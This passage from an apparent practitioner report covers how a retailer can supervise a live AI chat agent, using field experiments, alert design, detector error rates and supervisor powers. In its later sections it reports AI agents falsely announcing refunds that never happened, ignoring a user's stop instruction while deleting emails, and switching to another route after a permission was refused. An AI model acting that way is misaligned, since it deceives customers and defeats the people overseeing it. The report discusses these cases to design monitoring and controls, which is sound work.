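In the chats suitable for AI, duration fell by about 15%, but ratings also fell, by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so the AI agent may not have solved problems as well.

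In the chats that workers answered themselves, ratings rose by 0.091 points and duration fell by about 2%. Workers in the treatment group switched away from these chats less often, which suggests that the AI agent freed some of their attention. Because these chats made up 94% of the total, the small gain in them offset the larger loss in the other chats.

Workers took control of 65% of the chats they supervised. To see how the different takeovers went, the researchers matched each supervised chat with one that a control worker had handled from the start. They matched on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, the worker's past performance and how upset the customer seemed in the first message.

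| What happened in the chat | Share of supervised chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover after a technical alert | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change (−0.007) |
| Takeover after an emotional alert | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Takeover on the worker's own initiative | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.524 |
| No takeover | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.858 |

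The durations here differ from those reported by Lu and her co-authors, who analysed the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients directly as percentages. That reading is accurate only for small changes. A coefficient of −0.646 corresponds to a change of e^−0.646 − 1, which is a 48% cut rather than 65%. Likewise, 0.408 corresponds to a 50% rise rather than 41%.

Takeovers after technical alerts took longer than chats with a person from the start, but customers rated them about as highly. The margin of error for the difference in ratings runs from a loss of about 0.18 points to a gain of about 0.17, so any harm to ratings was probably small. Takeovers after emotional alerts did badly on every measure.

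Customers whose chats nobody took over came back no more often than the control group's customers, but they rated the service 0.858 points lower. When each change is weighted by its share of chats, these conversations account for about two thirds of the total loss in ratings, and those with emotional alerts account for less than a fifth. Even perfect handling of angry customers would therefore have left most of the loss in place. Lu and her co-authors think customers disliked how the AI agent communicated. That is plausible, and if it is right, the remedy is to improve the AI agent rather than have people take over more chats.

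### Late alerts and reduced effort

Lu and her co-authors give two linked reasons why emotional takeovers failed. The first is that the alerts came late. The average message counts imply that the AI agent had six or seven exchanges with the customer before an emotional takeover, compared with about three before a technical one and three or four before a worker stepped in unprompted. By the time of an emotional takeover, the customer's mood had soured, whereas in the other takeovers it was still only moderately negative.

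The second reason is that workers tried less hard. After an emotional alert they sent 8.9 messages on average, against 9.9 or 10.0 after other takeovers. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions, though they showed as much empathy. A language model that scored the transcripts classified 44% of their conversations as proactive, compared with 57% or 58% after other takeovers. The researchers interpret the reduced effort as learned helplessness, the tendency to stop trying after learning that effort makes no difference. Lu told Tuck that workers know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

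The evidence for lateness is stronger than the evidence for helplessness. A difference of one message in ten is real but modest, and it is hard to believe it accounts for much of a 0.928-point drop. Workers who join a conversation late may also have fewer questions left to ask. The researchers worked from chat logs, which record what workers did but not why. Pay is a simpler explanation, because Taobao's gig workers were paid by the piece and couldn't earn from another customer while they were calming an angry one.

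### What the comparison can and can't establish

Taobao randomised which workers had an AI agent, so the overall effects are fairly trustworthy. The effects of takeovers are less certain because Taobao did not randomise which chats ended in one, and matching cannot fully correct for that.

Suppose 100 customers open with the same calm question about a payment, and ten of them will become angry whoever answers. In the treatment group, those ten set off the emotional alert. The researchers match them with ten control customers who began just as calmly, but on average only one of those will become angry. The treated customers would give lower ratings even if the AI agent had done nothing wrong and the takeover had been excellent. The 0.928-point loss therefore combines the effects of the AI agent and the takeover with the effect of comparing angry customers with mostly calm ones.

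It also doesn't show whether a company should leave angry customers with the AI agent. The comparison is with customers who had a person from the beginning, and the angry customers might have given even lower ratings if the AI agent had carried on.

The same reasoning makes two of the other results more convincing. Customers whose requests went beyond what the AI agent could handle probably had harder problems than their matches, yet their ratings held up, which suggests that technical takeovers work. Chats without a takeover, in which neither the algorithm nor the worker identified a concern, should have received better ratings than their matches but received much worse ones.

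The evidence that stepping in unprompted works better is weaker. Workers chose those chats, and may have chosen ones they thought they could save. Ratings for these takeovers and emotional ones differ by 0.40 points, but a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent gives a standard error of 0.26, so chance could explain the gap. The 9.2-point gap in repeat contacts is much too large to be due to chance. Early intervention probably helps solve the customer's problem, but it is uncertain whether it also protects ratings.

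Customers rated only about 17% of all chats. The estimate for emotional takeovers uses 446 ratings from 1,908 chats, counting both the treated chats and their matches. That is a response rate of 23%, compared with 15% to 17% for the other three groups. If angry customers are more likely to leave a rating, the ratings make these conversations look worse on average than they were. Repeat contacts don't have this problem, because Taobao could count them for every chat.

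The retailer's circumstances differ from Taobao's. Each Taobao worker in the treatment group supervised only about 38 AI chats over the 17 days, or two or three per working day, which is a much lighter load than watching 80 at once. Taobao's AI agent also dates from 2024, and models have improved greatly since. A newer one would probably hit its technical limits less often and write more agreeable messages, so the 0.858-point loss is the least likely of these figures to apply to the retailer. There is less reason to think that better models have made angry customers easier to win back.

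### Other field experiments

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment at a lender in China that phoned customers who were late with a loan payment. Half of a random sample heard only from human callers. The other half heard from AI callers for the first five days and from people after that. By day five, the AI callers had collected less, with a gap equal to 12% of what the customers originally owed. After people took over, the gap shrank to 2 percentage points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Customers who had started with AI were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments.

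This is the best evidence that a person can repair most, but perhaps not all, of the damage from an AI's poor start. Everyone in the randomised sample eventually got a human caller, so part of the recovery might have happened anyway. But among smaller debts that the lender left with AI permanently, the gap was still about 5 points after a year, which suggests that the switch to a human caused most of the recovery. The setting is very different from a shop's live chat, because debtors gain by not cooperating, the AI callers were several years old, and the handover took place between phone calls, days after the first contact.

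Zhang and Narayandas (2026) studied 138 customer-service employees and more than 250,000 chats. The AI in their experiment suggested replies to employees and did not talk to customers itself, so the study provides little evidence about live oversight in general, but it is relevant to how an employee should take over a chat. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* reports that customers who had already dealt with a chatbot that failed them suspected they were still talking to a bot when an employee replied very quickly. Slower replies improved their mood.

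Despite that finding, it seems better to take over promptly than to add an artificial delay, and to have the person introduce themselves by name, as Spanish law requires anyway, then write something that only a person who had read the conversation would write. The experiment didn't test this approach or randomise whether customers met a bot first. According to *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the company gave employees the AI tool on many different dates, and the researchers checked that the timing was unrelated to the employees' characteristics. The comparison between customers who had met a bot and those who hadn't is therefore weaker than the main result.

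Zhang and Narayandas also found that faster, more empathetic replies barely improved the mood of customers who complained repeatedly. Their complaints came from recurring problems such as failed deliveries, which no message could fix. A supervisor who takes over such a chat needs the power to do something about the delivery.

Several other studies of AI in customer chat don't measure takeovers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment at Alibaba in which the AI only drafted messages for employees. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a newer AI agent that questions customers and decides where to send them. In tests, more than 90% of the chats it handed over needed a person, and it handed over more than 90% of the chats that needed one. These results are encouraging for technical handovers, but they don't show whether real customers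 were better off afterwards.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) is the most recent comparison of AI and human staff. Javo, which sells an AI sales agent, ran the randomised trial on 100 websites from May to September 2026. On the 20 sites with staffed live chat, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with the AI agent bought, booked or became a sales lead, against 11.20% of those who chatted with the site's employees. The AI agent introduced itself as an AI. By contrast, in an experiment that Luo and colleagues published in 2019, telling customers at the start that they were talking to a bot cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

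So customers may mind AI much less than they used to, at least while they are shopping. But Tannenbaum works for the vendor. Visitors also chose whether to start a chat, so the people who chatted with the AI agent may have differed from those who chatted with employees. The finding may not apply to complaints either, because someone choosing a sofa is in a better mood than someone whose sofa arrived broken.

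### When the retailer's supervisors should take over

A person should most clearly take over when a customer makes a request that the AI agent can't or mustn't handle. The software should pass the chat to a person immediately instead of letting the AI agent keep trying. For example, if the customer who wants a refund for her cracked kettle mentions that it also gave her an electric shock, the chat now involves a safety problem, and a person should answer the next message.

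Supervisors should also be free to step in without waiting for an alert. The Taobao results support this, though not conclusively, and there may never be an alert if the customer believes a false answer.

An alert for anger should still lead to a takeover, because nothing in the Taobao data shows that angry customers do better with the AI agent. But after each one, the retailer should look for an earlier message that should have triggered an alert. Often this will be a repeated question or a second failed attempt at the same task. Customers who ask for a person should get one even if they don't sound angry.

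The retailer should also prepare for more takeovers than it expects. It assumes 30 an hour, but at Taobao's rate of 65%, its supervisors would take over 390 chats an hour. A modern AI agent should need far fewer takeovers than Taobao's did in 2024. But Taobao had already filtered out the 94% of chats it considered unsuitable for AI, while the retailer plans to give its AI agent every chat.

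## Choose the warning signals and set the alerts

About 80 conversations are in progress at peak and supervisors' attention may lapse, so software has to select which conversations a supervisor sees. The retailer must decide which signals should trigger an alert and how strong they must be. Google's and Amazon's products can both monitor the customer's mood, but mood is a fairly weak signal on its own, so the retailer will need several others.

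### From a customer's message to the supervisor's screen

When a customer complains to an AI agent, "You've told me that twice already," Google's supervisor assist scores the message from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive) and updates a running score for the conversation. If the result matches one of the company's rules, the software publishes an alert and shows the conversation on a supervisor's screen. Supervisors see only flagged conversations and can click a button to transfer the customer to a member of staff. Google Cloud's *User guide* for AI agents describes this for phone calls, so a retailer with a chat agent should confirm that it also works for chat.

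Google Cloud's *User guide* for human agents describes alert rules that test the sentiment score or use "AI coach", which checks the conversation against a condition the company has written. A company can also combine the two. If it joins them with AND, an alert needs both a low score and a matching condition, so there are fewer false alarms but more misses. With OR, either is enough. Google's sample rules set the threshold at −0.01, barely below neutral, so a customer reporting a broken kettle could cross it with the first message. A retailer that copied the samples unchanged would probably give its supervisors too many alerts to handle.

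Amazon Connect, AWS's call-centre product, works similarly. According to AWS's *Create Contact Lens rules using the Connect Customer admin website*, a rule can look for exact words, a meaning described in plain language, or an AI agent's escalation to a person. It can also check whether sentiment has stayed negative over a recent period, such as the last two minutes. AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer launches real-time dashboard alerts from conversational analytics* (2026) announced in June that alerts from live calls and chats now appear on the supervisor's dashboard, though its example is a call with an employee, not an AI agent.

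With both products, supervisors may see no warning when conversations go wrong. Amazon's rules treat a conversation with no sentiment data as neutral, so if the scoring breaks down, no rule for negative sentiment can fire and the dashboard looks the same as it would if conversations were going well. Google's guide warns of a combination of settings that publishes scores only after an alert but never publishes alerts, so neither arrives. The retailer therefore needs a separate check that scores are still coming in.

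### Low scores and falling scores

A rule that tests single messages would react to one sharp remark. A moving average smooths the scores, and a common version is

A_t = w × s_t + (1 − w) × A_(t−1)

where s_t is the score of message t, A_t is the average after that message, and w is the weight of the newest score. Suppose a customer's first four messages score 0.2, −0.1, −0.5 and −0.8, w is 0.5, and the average starts at the first score.

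| Message | Score | Moving average (w = 0.5) | Plain average of all messages | Fall from the best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.225 | −0.133 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −0.5125 | −0.3 | 1.0 |

With the moving average, an alert set at −0.2 fires at the third message and one set at −0.5 fires at the fourth. With a plain average, the −0.2 alert fires one message later and the −0.5 alert doesn't fire at all. A plain average also reacts more slowly as the chat gets longer, because each new message counts for less. The retailer should ask its vendor which average the system uses. Google's sample output shows scores of 0.001 and −1 with an average of −0.4995, which is consistent with either method.

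Even a one-message delay in an alert may matter. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that emotional alerts in the Taobao experiment arrived only after frustration had built up.

A low score and a falling score can also mean different things. A customer whose parcel is lost may start at −0.6 and stay there however well the AI agent does. An alert based on the level would go off immediately, although the AI agent has done nothing wrong. Another customer may start at 0.7 and fall to 0, which is still neutral, but something in the conversation has probably disappointed them. The sentiment rules in Google's and Amazon's guides test the level, but Google can publish the score of every message, so the retailer's engineers could calculate the fall themselves. It seems sensible, though untested, to rely mainly on the fall and use the level only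 for very low scores.

### When a contented customer has a wrong answer

Suppose the AI agent tells the customer with the cracked kettle that her refund is on its way, but the refund never went through. She can't see the shop's payment records, so she replies "Brilliant, thank you!" and leaves. A sentiment score reflects her reaction to what the AI agent told her, so her message scores close to 1 and no threshold would catch the failed refund.

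When AI agents fail, they often make this kind of mistake. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from eight families of models. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, the agent's last message claimed a success that had not happened. The share was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That may explain the difference, although Advani cautions that one such setting can't establish the cause. An online shop could give customers a similar check by having its payment system, not the language model, send each refund confirmation.

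Asking people whether a conversation seems satisfactory doesn't solve the problem either. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had three people rate 150 simulated retail and airline conversations without knowing whether the AI agent had completed the task. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed. Of all 150, 57.3% had failed. Knowing that the raters were satisfied therefore gave no information about whether the customer had got what they came for. (The sample contained an unusually large share of failures, so 57% isn't an estimate of how often AI agents fail.)

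Real users often stay quiet as well. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that had gone wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many of these users sent only one message. Among longer failed conversations the share was 50%, which is probably the better guide to support chats. Newer models failed much less often when they answered a sample of the same opening messages, but most of their failures were still invisible. The conversations came from general ChatGPT users, who had less at stake than someone waiting for a refund.

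### Five signals that don't depend on mood

| Signal | Example | How software can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a person | "Can I talk to someone?" | Match phrases, or have a language model recognise the meaning |
| Repeated question | The customer asks about the refund for the third time | Compare each message with the customer's earlier ones |
| Changed intent | A refund request turns into a report of an electric shock | Classify each message and check it against the topics the AI agent may handle |
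| Failed action | The AI agent announces a refund that was never made | Compare the AI agent's messages with the log of tool calls |
| Unauthorised promise | The AI agent offers a free replacement as well as a refund | Have a second language model compare each offer with the written policy |

After a **request for a person**, the software can pass the chat straight to staff without judging the customer's mood. *Helping Customers in Distress* describes a handover detector at the bank NatWest that did well in tests, but NatWest used a set of trigger phrases, and real customers will find other ways to ask. The software should also check the log to confirm that the transfer took place.

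**Repeated messages** are a promising warning signal. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) studied 555 conversations with an automated assistant that booked appointments and routed callers. About 8% of messages repeated an earlier one, compared with 2.1% in a dataset that researchers had built with cooperative volunteers. Frustrated customers often repeated themselves rather than using angry words. But repetition also caused false alarms, because a customer who answers "no" to five proposed appointments may be calm.

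A **changed intent** resembles the technical alerts at Taobao. Customers' ratings held up after the takeovers those alerts prompted, so this signal has the best evidence from real customers.

**Failed actions** are easy to detect when the shop's software returns an error, and the AI agent will usually notice them too. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), AI agents recognised a problem in 91.3% of trials in which a tool timed out, was missing or had a renamed input, but in only 58.8% of trials in which the tool returned a plausible but wrong value. An alert for error messages would also miss these wrong values because they don't produce an error message.

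A false claim of success is easier to catch than a wrong value. Ordinary software can search the AI agent's messages for phrases such as "has been refunded" and raise an alert if the log contains no successful refund. Advani used such phrase matching to label failed conversations, and a person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5%. The retailer would need to adapt the phrases to its own AI agent, but this is probably the most useful alert it could build for the money.

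**Unauthorised promises** are the hardest to detect, because the software has to interpret both the promise and the policy. Catching Cursor's invented login rule would have required this kind of check. The evidence on using a language model as the judge is mixed. In tests by Bodhwani and colleagues, a judge that could see the tool calls and the customer's goal did reasonably well. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. Its AUC (the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure) was 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Advani tested five older judges on the narrower problem of false claims of success, and none exceeded an AUC of 0.65, even with the full task description. They tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks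 it had not seen.

Microsoft's *The Key Facets of AI Evaluation in the Contact Center* suggests judging sentiment during the conversation and correctness after it ends. That is reasonable for long explanations that take time to verify, but it is a bad rule for refunds, because software can compare a claimed refund with the payment log within seconds, while the customer is still there. Cost needn't prevent live checks. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025) proposes a small language model that monitors every conversation for breakdowns and calls a larger model only when necessary.

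The AI agent's own requests for help are worth having, but the retailer should not rely on them alone. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that readiness to escalate differs widely between models, even within one family. Some models are overconfident, while others escalate decisions they could have handled. The way customers talk also affects how often the AI agent hands off a conversation. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a neutral simulated customer got a handoff in 3.8% of the conversations where one was possible. A simulated customer who kept talking after the AI agent's decision got one in 31.2%, or 179 conversations, and 152 of those counted as wrong endings in the test. The retailer should measure the AI agent's requests for help like any other signal, and measure them again whenever it changes the model.

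### How accurate are the detectors?

*What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) is the best recent test of sentiment analysis in customer support. Potteiger used the language model GPT-5.4 to label 70,450 conversations from an online fundraising platform, then compared the labels with the 3,911 ratings that customers had left. About 9% of those ratings were low (three or below out of five). The label of "negative" tone caught 30% of the conversations with low ratings and was right 29% of the time. The same model's estimates of customer satisfaction caught 31% and were right 51% of the time.

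So the better question mainly reduced false alarms, and both methods missed more than two thirds of the unhappy customers. One customer wrote a few civil messages about a refund that wouldn't go through, thanked the employee, and then left a rating of 1. Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the labels, but the results don't make either method look good. The model also read complete conversations, while a live alert has to be based on an unfinished one.

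Hernandez Caralt and colleagues got better results with a language model. They asked three experts to mark which of the 555 conversations showed frustration and then tried several detectors:

- A keyword list of insults, swearing and negative words never raised a false alarm, but it caught only 1% of frustrated customers.
- A sentiment model that read the customer's latest message caught 58%, and 51% of its alerts were right.
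- The same sentiment model, given the whole conversation, caught 92%, but only 34% of its alerts were right. The assistant's apologies made calm conversations look negative.
- GPT-4o, given the whole conversation and a description of frustration, caught 96%, and 74% of its alerts were right.

The retailer should therefore prefer a language model that can follow the whole exchange. If it uses a conventional sentiment model instead, it should score only the customer's messages. The experts agreed only moderately with one another about who was frustrated, which limits how accurate any detector can appear. NatWest had the same difficulty, and its human and AI ratings of frustration agreed only about 60% of the time.

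Frustration is especially hard to detect in very short replies. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied patients' answers to an AI agent that makes follow-up calls after eye treatment. About 59% of the answers were only one or two words long. Five language models that read the transcripts each caught only three or four of 39 frustrated one-word answers. When one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was given the recordings, it caught 23 if told to attend to how the patient spoke, but only four with a neutral instruction. A newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did slightly worse with sound than with text. Adding voice is therefore an unreliable remedy, and it is high-risk under EU law if the software infers emotion from it. In a text chat, only the surrounding conversation can show whether a customer who writes "fine" is satisfied.

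#### Predicting trouble before it arrives

Ideally, an alert would fire before the customer became angry. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of early warning in Reddit arguments, using software that reads one comment at a time and predicts whether the discussion will end in a personal attack. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models. The best model classified about 71% of conversations correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and its correct alerts came about four comments before the attack. It also raised false alarms on 34% of the discussions that stayed civil.

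In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) reduced the false alarms by having the software delay some alerts. When a discussion became tense, a language model wrote ten possible next replies. If at least eight of them calmed the discussion, the software held back its alert until the next real comment. False alarms fell from 34.3% to 26.7% of civil discussions, but the share of attacks it caught fell from 76.1% to 68.4%. Overall accuracy didn't change. Nine volunteers who played the same game had a false-alarm rate of 15.6% by their second round, though they caught only 55.6% of the attacks.

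Waiting to send an alert is a poor idea when a refund fails, because the problem won't fix itself. The choice is harder for mood alerts because some customers calm down, but the Taobao results suggest that late alerts are harmful. The retailer could show supervisors an early mood alert as a low priority and raise the priority if the customer's next message is no better.

A smaller line of research predicts the handover itself. *Time to Transfer* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task of marking each message in a chatbot conversation as normal or as a point where a person should take over. Its scoring method, which *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (2021) also uses, allows small timing errors but penalises handovers that come too early or too late. The retailer could score its alerts similarly, treating an alert that arrives one message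 late as still useful but counting one that arrives as the customer is leaving as a miss.

### Why most alerts may be false

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when few conversations need a person. Suppose the retailer's alerts catch 80% of the 30 chats an hour that need one, and fire wrongly on 5% of the other 570. That gives 24 true alerts and 28.5 false ones, so only 46% are true. In general,

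share of alerts that are true = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the share of chats that need a person, s is the share of those that the alerts catch, and f is the share of the remaining chats that set off a false alarm. If half of all chats needed a person, the same detector would be right 94% of the time.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The figures for the three settings below are invented, but real detectors show the same pattern.

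| Threshold | Share caught | False-alarm rate | True alerts an hour | False alarms an hour | Misses an hour | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 10% | 27 | 57 | 3 | 32% |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 24 | 28.5 | 6 | 46% |
| Strict | 60% | 2% | 18 | 11.4 | 12 | 61% |

The retailer can choose between them by comparing the extra false alarms with the extra catches. Moving from strict to middle catches six more chats but adds about 17 false alarms, or roughly three per extra catch. Moving from middle to loose catches three more but adds 28.5 false alarms, or nearly ten per extra catch. If a miss does the retailer about as much harm as five false alarms, the middle setting is best. If it does as much harm as 20, as a missed safety complaint easily could, the loose setting is better. The retailer can therefore set different thresholds for different signals.

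Published detectors would do worse than the middle setting. The next table applies their measured error rates to the retailer's 600 chats.

| Detector | What it was meant to find | Caught, of 30 | False alarms an hour | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative tone, Potteiger | Low rating | 9 | 40 | 18% |
| Estimated satisfaction, Potteiger | Low rating | 9 | 17 | 35% |
| Sentiment of latest message, Hernandez Caralt and colleagues | Frustration | 17 | 160 | 10% |
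| GPT-4o on whole conversation, Hernandez Caralt and colleagues | Frustration | 29 | 97 | 23% |
| Forecast with waiting, Kim and colleagues | Personal attack | 21 | 152 | 12% |

GPT-4o's alerts were right 74% of the time in the original study because about a third of those customers were frustrated. If only 5% had been, the figure would fall to 23%. Buyers should ask a vendor for the false-alarm rate among ordinary chats, not just the share of alerts that were right in a test. The comparison is rough because a low rating, frustration and a personal attack are all different from needing a person, the error rates may change in a new setting, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But it suggests that the retailer won't reach 80% and 5% with a mood detector alone.

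Combining signals helps, but catching more chats still means more false alarms. Suppose two signals each catch 60% of the chats that need a person, each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, and err independently. An alert triggered by either signal (OR) catches 25 of the 30 chats, with 56 false alarms an hour. Requiring both signals (AND) cuts the false alarms to one or two an hour but catches only 11 chats. Real signals overlap, because an annoyed customer often repeats a question and writes more sharply, so the second signal usually adds less than this. It makes sense to use OR for precise signals, such as a claimed refund with no payment, and AND for vague ones, such as a worsening mood together with a repeated question.

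The retailer can also use the expected alert rate to detect a broken feed. At 52.5 alerts an hour, it should see almost nine every ten minutes at peak. If alerts arrive independently, the chance of seeing none in ten minutes is e^(−8.75), or about 1 in 6,000. Ten minutes without an alert at peak should therefore trigger a separate alarm.

### How many alerts can a supervisor handle?

People who receive many false alarms begin to ignore alarms, including the true ones. In a laboratory experiment that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton published in 1995, about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If the retailer's supervisors did the same and couldn't tell true alerts from false ones, they would open about 46% of their alerts and reach only 11 of the 24 true ones. The alerts would then catch 37% of the chats, instead of the 80% they would catch if supervisors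 opened every alert.

Supervisors should do better than that if each alert shows its reason and the message that triggered it. "Refund claimed, no payment found" is much easier to judge than "sentiment −0.31". There is less direct evidence from people who monitor conversations. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 62% of users of a tool that warned of hostile discussions called false alarms a common problem. That shows that false alarms annoyed users, but not that users stopped paying attention.

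Chemical plants and refineries have worked on this problem for decades. Under the American standard ISA-18.2, an average of about six alarms an hour per operator is very likely to be acceptable, and about 12 is the most an operator can manage. If one supervisor received all of the retailer's 52.5 alerts an hour, the load would be more than four times that maximum.

These limits are only a rough guide for a support team. One fault in a plant can set off dozens of connected alarms, whereas most chats go wrong separately. A supervisor may also be able to dismiss a false chat alert in a few seconds, but a true one can take minutes. At 12 alerts an hour, of which 46% are true, a supervisor would have five or six conversations to take over. If each took eight minutes, those alone would fill about 44 minutes of the hour. For supervisors who also answer customers, 12 an hour therefore looks closer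 to a maximum than a target. A supervisor who only checks alerts and passes the true ones to colleagues could probably handle more.

The retailer can reduce the number of alerts without making its detectors stricter. Customers who ask for a person can go straight to staff, because a supervisor has nothing to decide. If several signals fire in the same chat, the software should show one alert that lists all the reasons. If 20 customers ask about the same unexpected logout or the same wrong price within an hour, one alert about the pattern is more useful than 20 separate ones.

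### Set the first thresholds from pilot chats

Vendors' default thresholds can't reflect how the retailer's customers write or how often its AI agent fails. During the pilot, the retailer should collect scores and have staff mark the chats that need a person, then check how many of those chats each threshold would have caught. Google's "pure monitoring" mode suits this because it publishes a score for every customer message without publishing alerts. Amazon's rules don't run on stored conversations, so the retailer would have to set them up before the pilot starts or rebuild them in other software.

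Staff must read some chats that no signal flagged, because otherwise they can't count the misses. If 5% of chats need a person, staff have to read about 2,000 randomly chosen chats to find 100 that did. If the alerts caught 80 of those 100, the share they catch overall would probably be between about 71% and 87%. If a pilot found only ten such chats and the alerts caught eight, that share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly half to nearly all, which is too wide a range for choosing a threshold.

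## Name the supervisors and give them the means to intervene

At 52.5 alerts an hour, the retailer will need several supervisors at peak. It must decide which of them is responsible for the AI agent as a whole and how each may intervene.

### What a name adds to a team on duty

A team can respond to every alert without anyone being responsible for the AI agent. If the agent starts confirming a wrong price, five supervisors might each correct the price for one customer without anyone considering whether to stop the agent. The named supervisor makes that decision, while colleagues handle most of the alerts.

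The named supervisor needs a deputy to take charge during breaks and whenever the supervisor is busy with a customer. Each shift should end with a recorded handover. The outgoing supervisor lists the open alerts, the refunds on hold, any function that is switched off and any known problem, such as a misprinted price in that morning's email. The incoming supervisor accepts the list in writing, with the time, so that the log shows exactly one person in charge at every minute.

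The named supervisor must also be able to stop the AI agent without asking anyone. If a manager has to approve the stop and takes half an hour to answer the phone at peak, about 300 more customers will have started a chat by then. A needless stop annoys customers, but the supervisor can reverse it. It therefore makes sense to make stopping easy and restarting harder, for instance by having a second person confirm that the fault has gone. As in the EDPS checklist, nobody should suffer for using this power, even if the stop was unnecessary.

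### One owner, or whoever is available?

In Google's monitoring desktop, supervisors click "Make me available" and the software assigns each new call to the next person in turn, according to Google Cloud. This shares out the work and gives each call one supervisor. But it can also make a wider fault harder to notice, because six customers with the same complaint may reach six different supervisors. The system also depends on supervisors remembering to click, so the retailer should test what happens to an alert when nobody has.

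Showing every alert to everyone would probably be worse than assigning each one to a named supervisor. If one person finds 70% of faults, two people working independently should find 1 − 0.3², or 91%. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews experiments in which pairs fell well short of this. In two aviation studies, pairs monitoring an autopilot detected no more failures than individuals did. In simulations of a chemical plant, people checked the automation less when they had a partner, and in one of them the pair together did not make significantly more checks than one person alone. Psychologists call this social loafing. It is worst when nobody can tell who contributed what, which is a good reason to put one person's name on each alert.

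A second check works better when it follows the first. Cymek ran two experiments in which people searched images for rare targets, and pairs who worked one after the other found more than individuals. This was true even when the second person could see the first person's marks and spent less time searching. The retailer would therefore gain more from having a colleague review some finished chats than from having a second person watch the same dashboard.

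None of these experiments compared a named owner with a rota, so the case for naming someone rests on inference. The retailer can use both, sending each alert to one available supervisor in rotation and naming one person who is accountable for the AI agent.

### Six powers, from reading to stopping

| Power | Who should hold it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Read the conversation | Every supervisor | The chat looks fine because the screen leaves out the tool calls |
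| Guide the AI agent with a private instruction | Every supervisor | The AI agent misapplies or ignores the instruction |
| Approve or refuse an action | Every supervisor up to a spending limit, and the named supervisor above it | The supervisor approves by habit, or the AI agent tries another route after a refusal |
| Take over the chat | Every supervisor | The AI agent keeps acting, or the supervisor relies on a false summary |
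| Withdraw one function, such as refunds | Named supervisor and deputy | The AI agent keeps promising refunds it can no longer issue |
| Stop the AI agent for all customers | Named supervisor and deputy | The supervisor hesitates, or about 80 customers lose their chat with nobody to answer them |

Products may supply only some of these powers. AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens launches new real-time dashboard* (2025) announced a screen from which supervisors can listen to a conversation, take it over or change an employee's status, but it is meant for supervising human staff. Google's transfer button affects only the conversation in which a supervisor clicks it. Buyers should ask about the last two powers in the table, because they are the ones that matter when the same error is spreading through many chats.

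Guidance is the weakest way to prevent an action, because the AI agent may not follow it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop. A private instruction is fine for reminding the agent to mention a spare part, but a supervisor who wants to prevent a payment needs a control that blocks it.

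An agent may work around a supervisor's refusal. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that after they refused several permission requests, the agent continued with another approach. A shop's AI agent that can't refund €400 might offer €400 in store credit instead. A refusal should therefore cover the result as well as the particular tool call, and the software should block every tool that could produce that result until a supervisor allows it.

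Turning off one function is often better than stopping the whole AI agent. The parcel firm DPD disabled part of its chatbot in 2024 after it swore at a customer, according to TechRadar's *The hidden vigilance tax of AI in customer experience*. If the retailer's refunds go wrong, the named supervisor can turn off the refund function and leave parcel tracking running. The software must also update the agent's instructions, or the agent will keep offering refunds.

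The retailer needs to build a fallback for a complete stop in advance, such as a message that collects each customer's details and puts them in a queue for staff. Without one, a supervisor who knows that a stop will leave 80 people with an unresponsive chat window is likely to wait too long.

### A takeover, step by step

Suppose the AI agent has just requested a refund for the cracked kettle, and the payment system hasn't yet replied. The customer then mentions that the kettle gave her an electric shock, and a supervisor clicks to take over.

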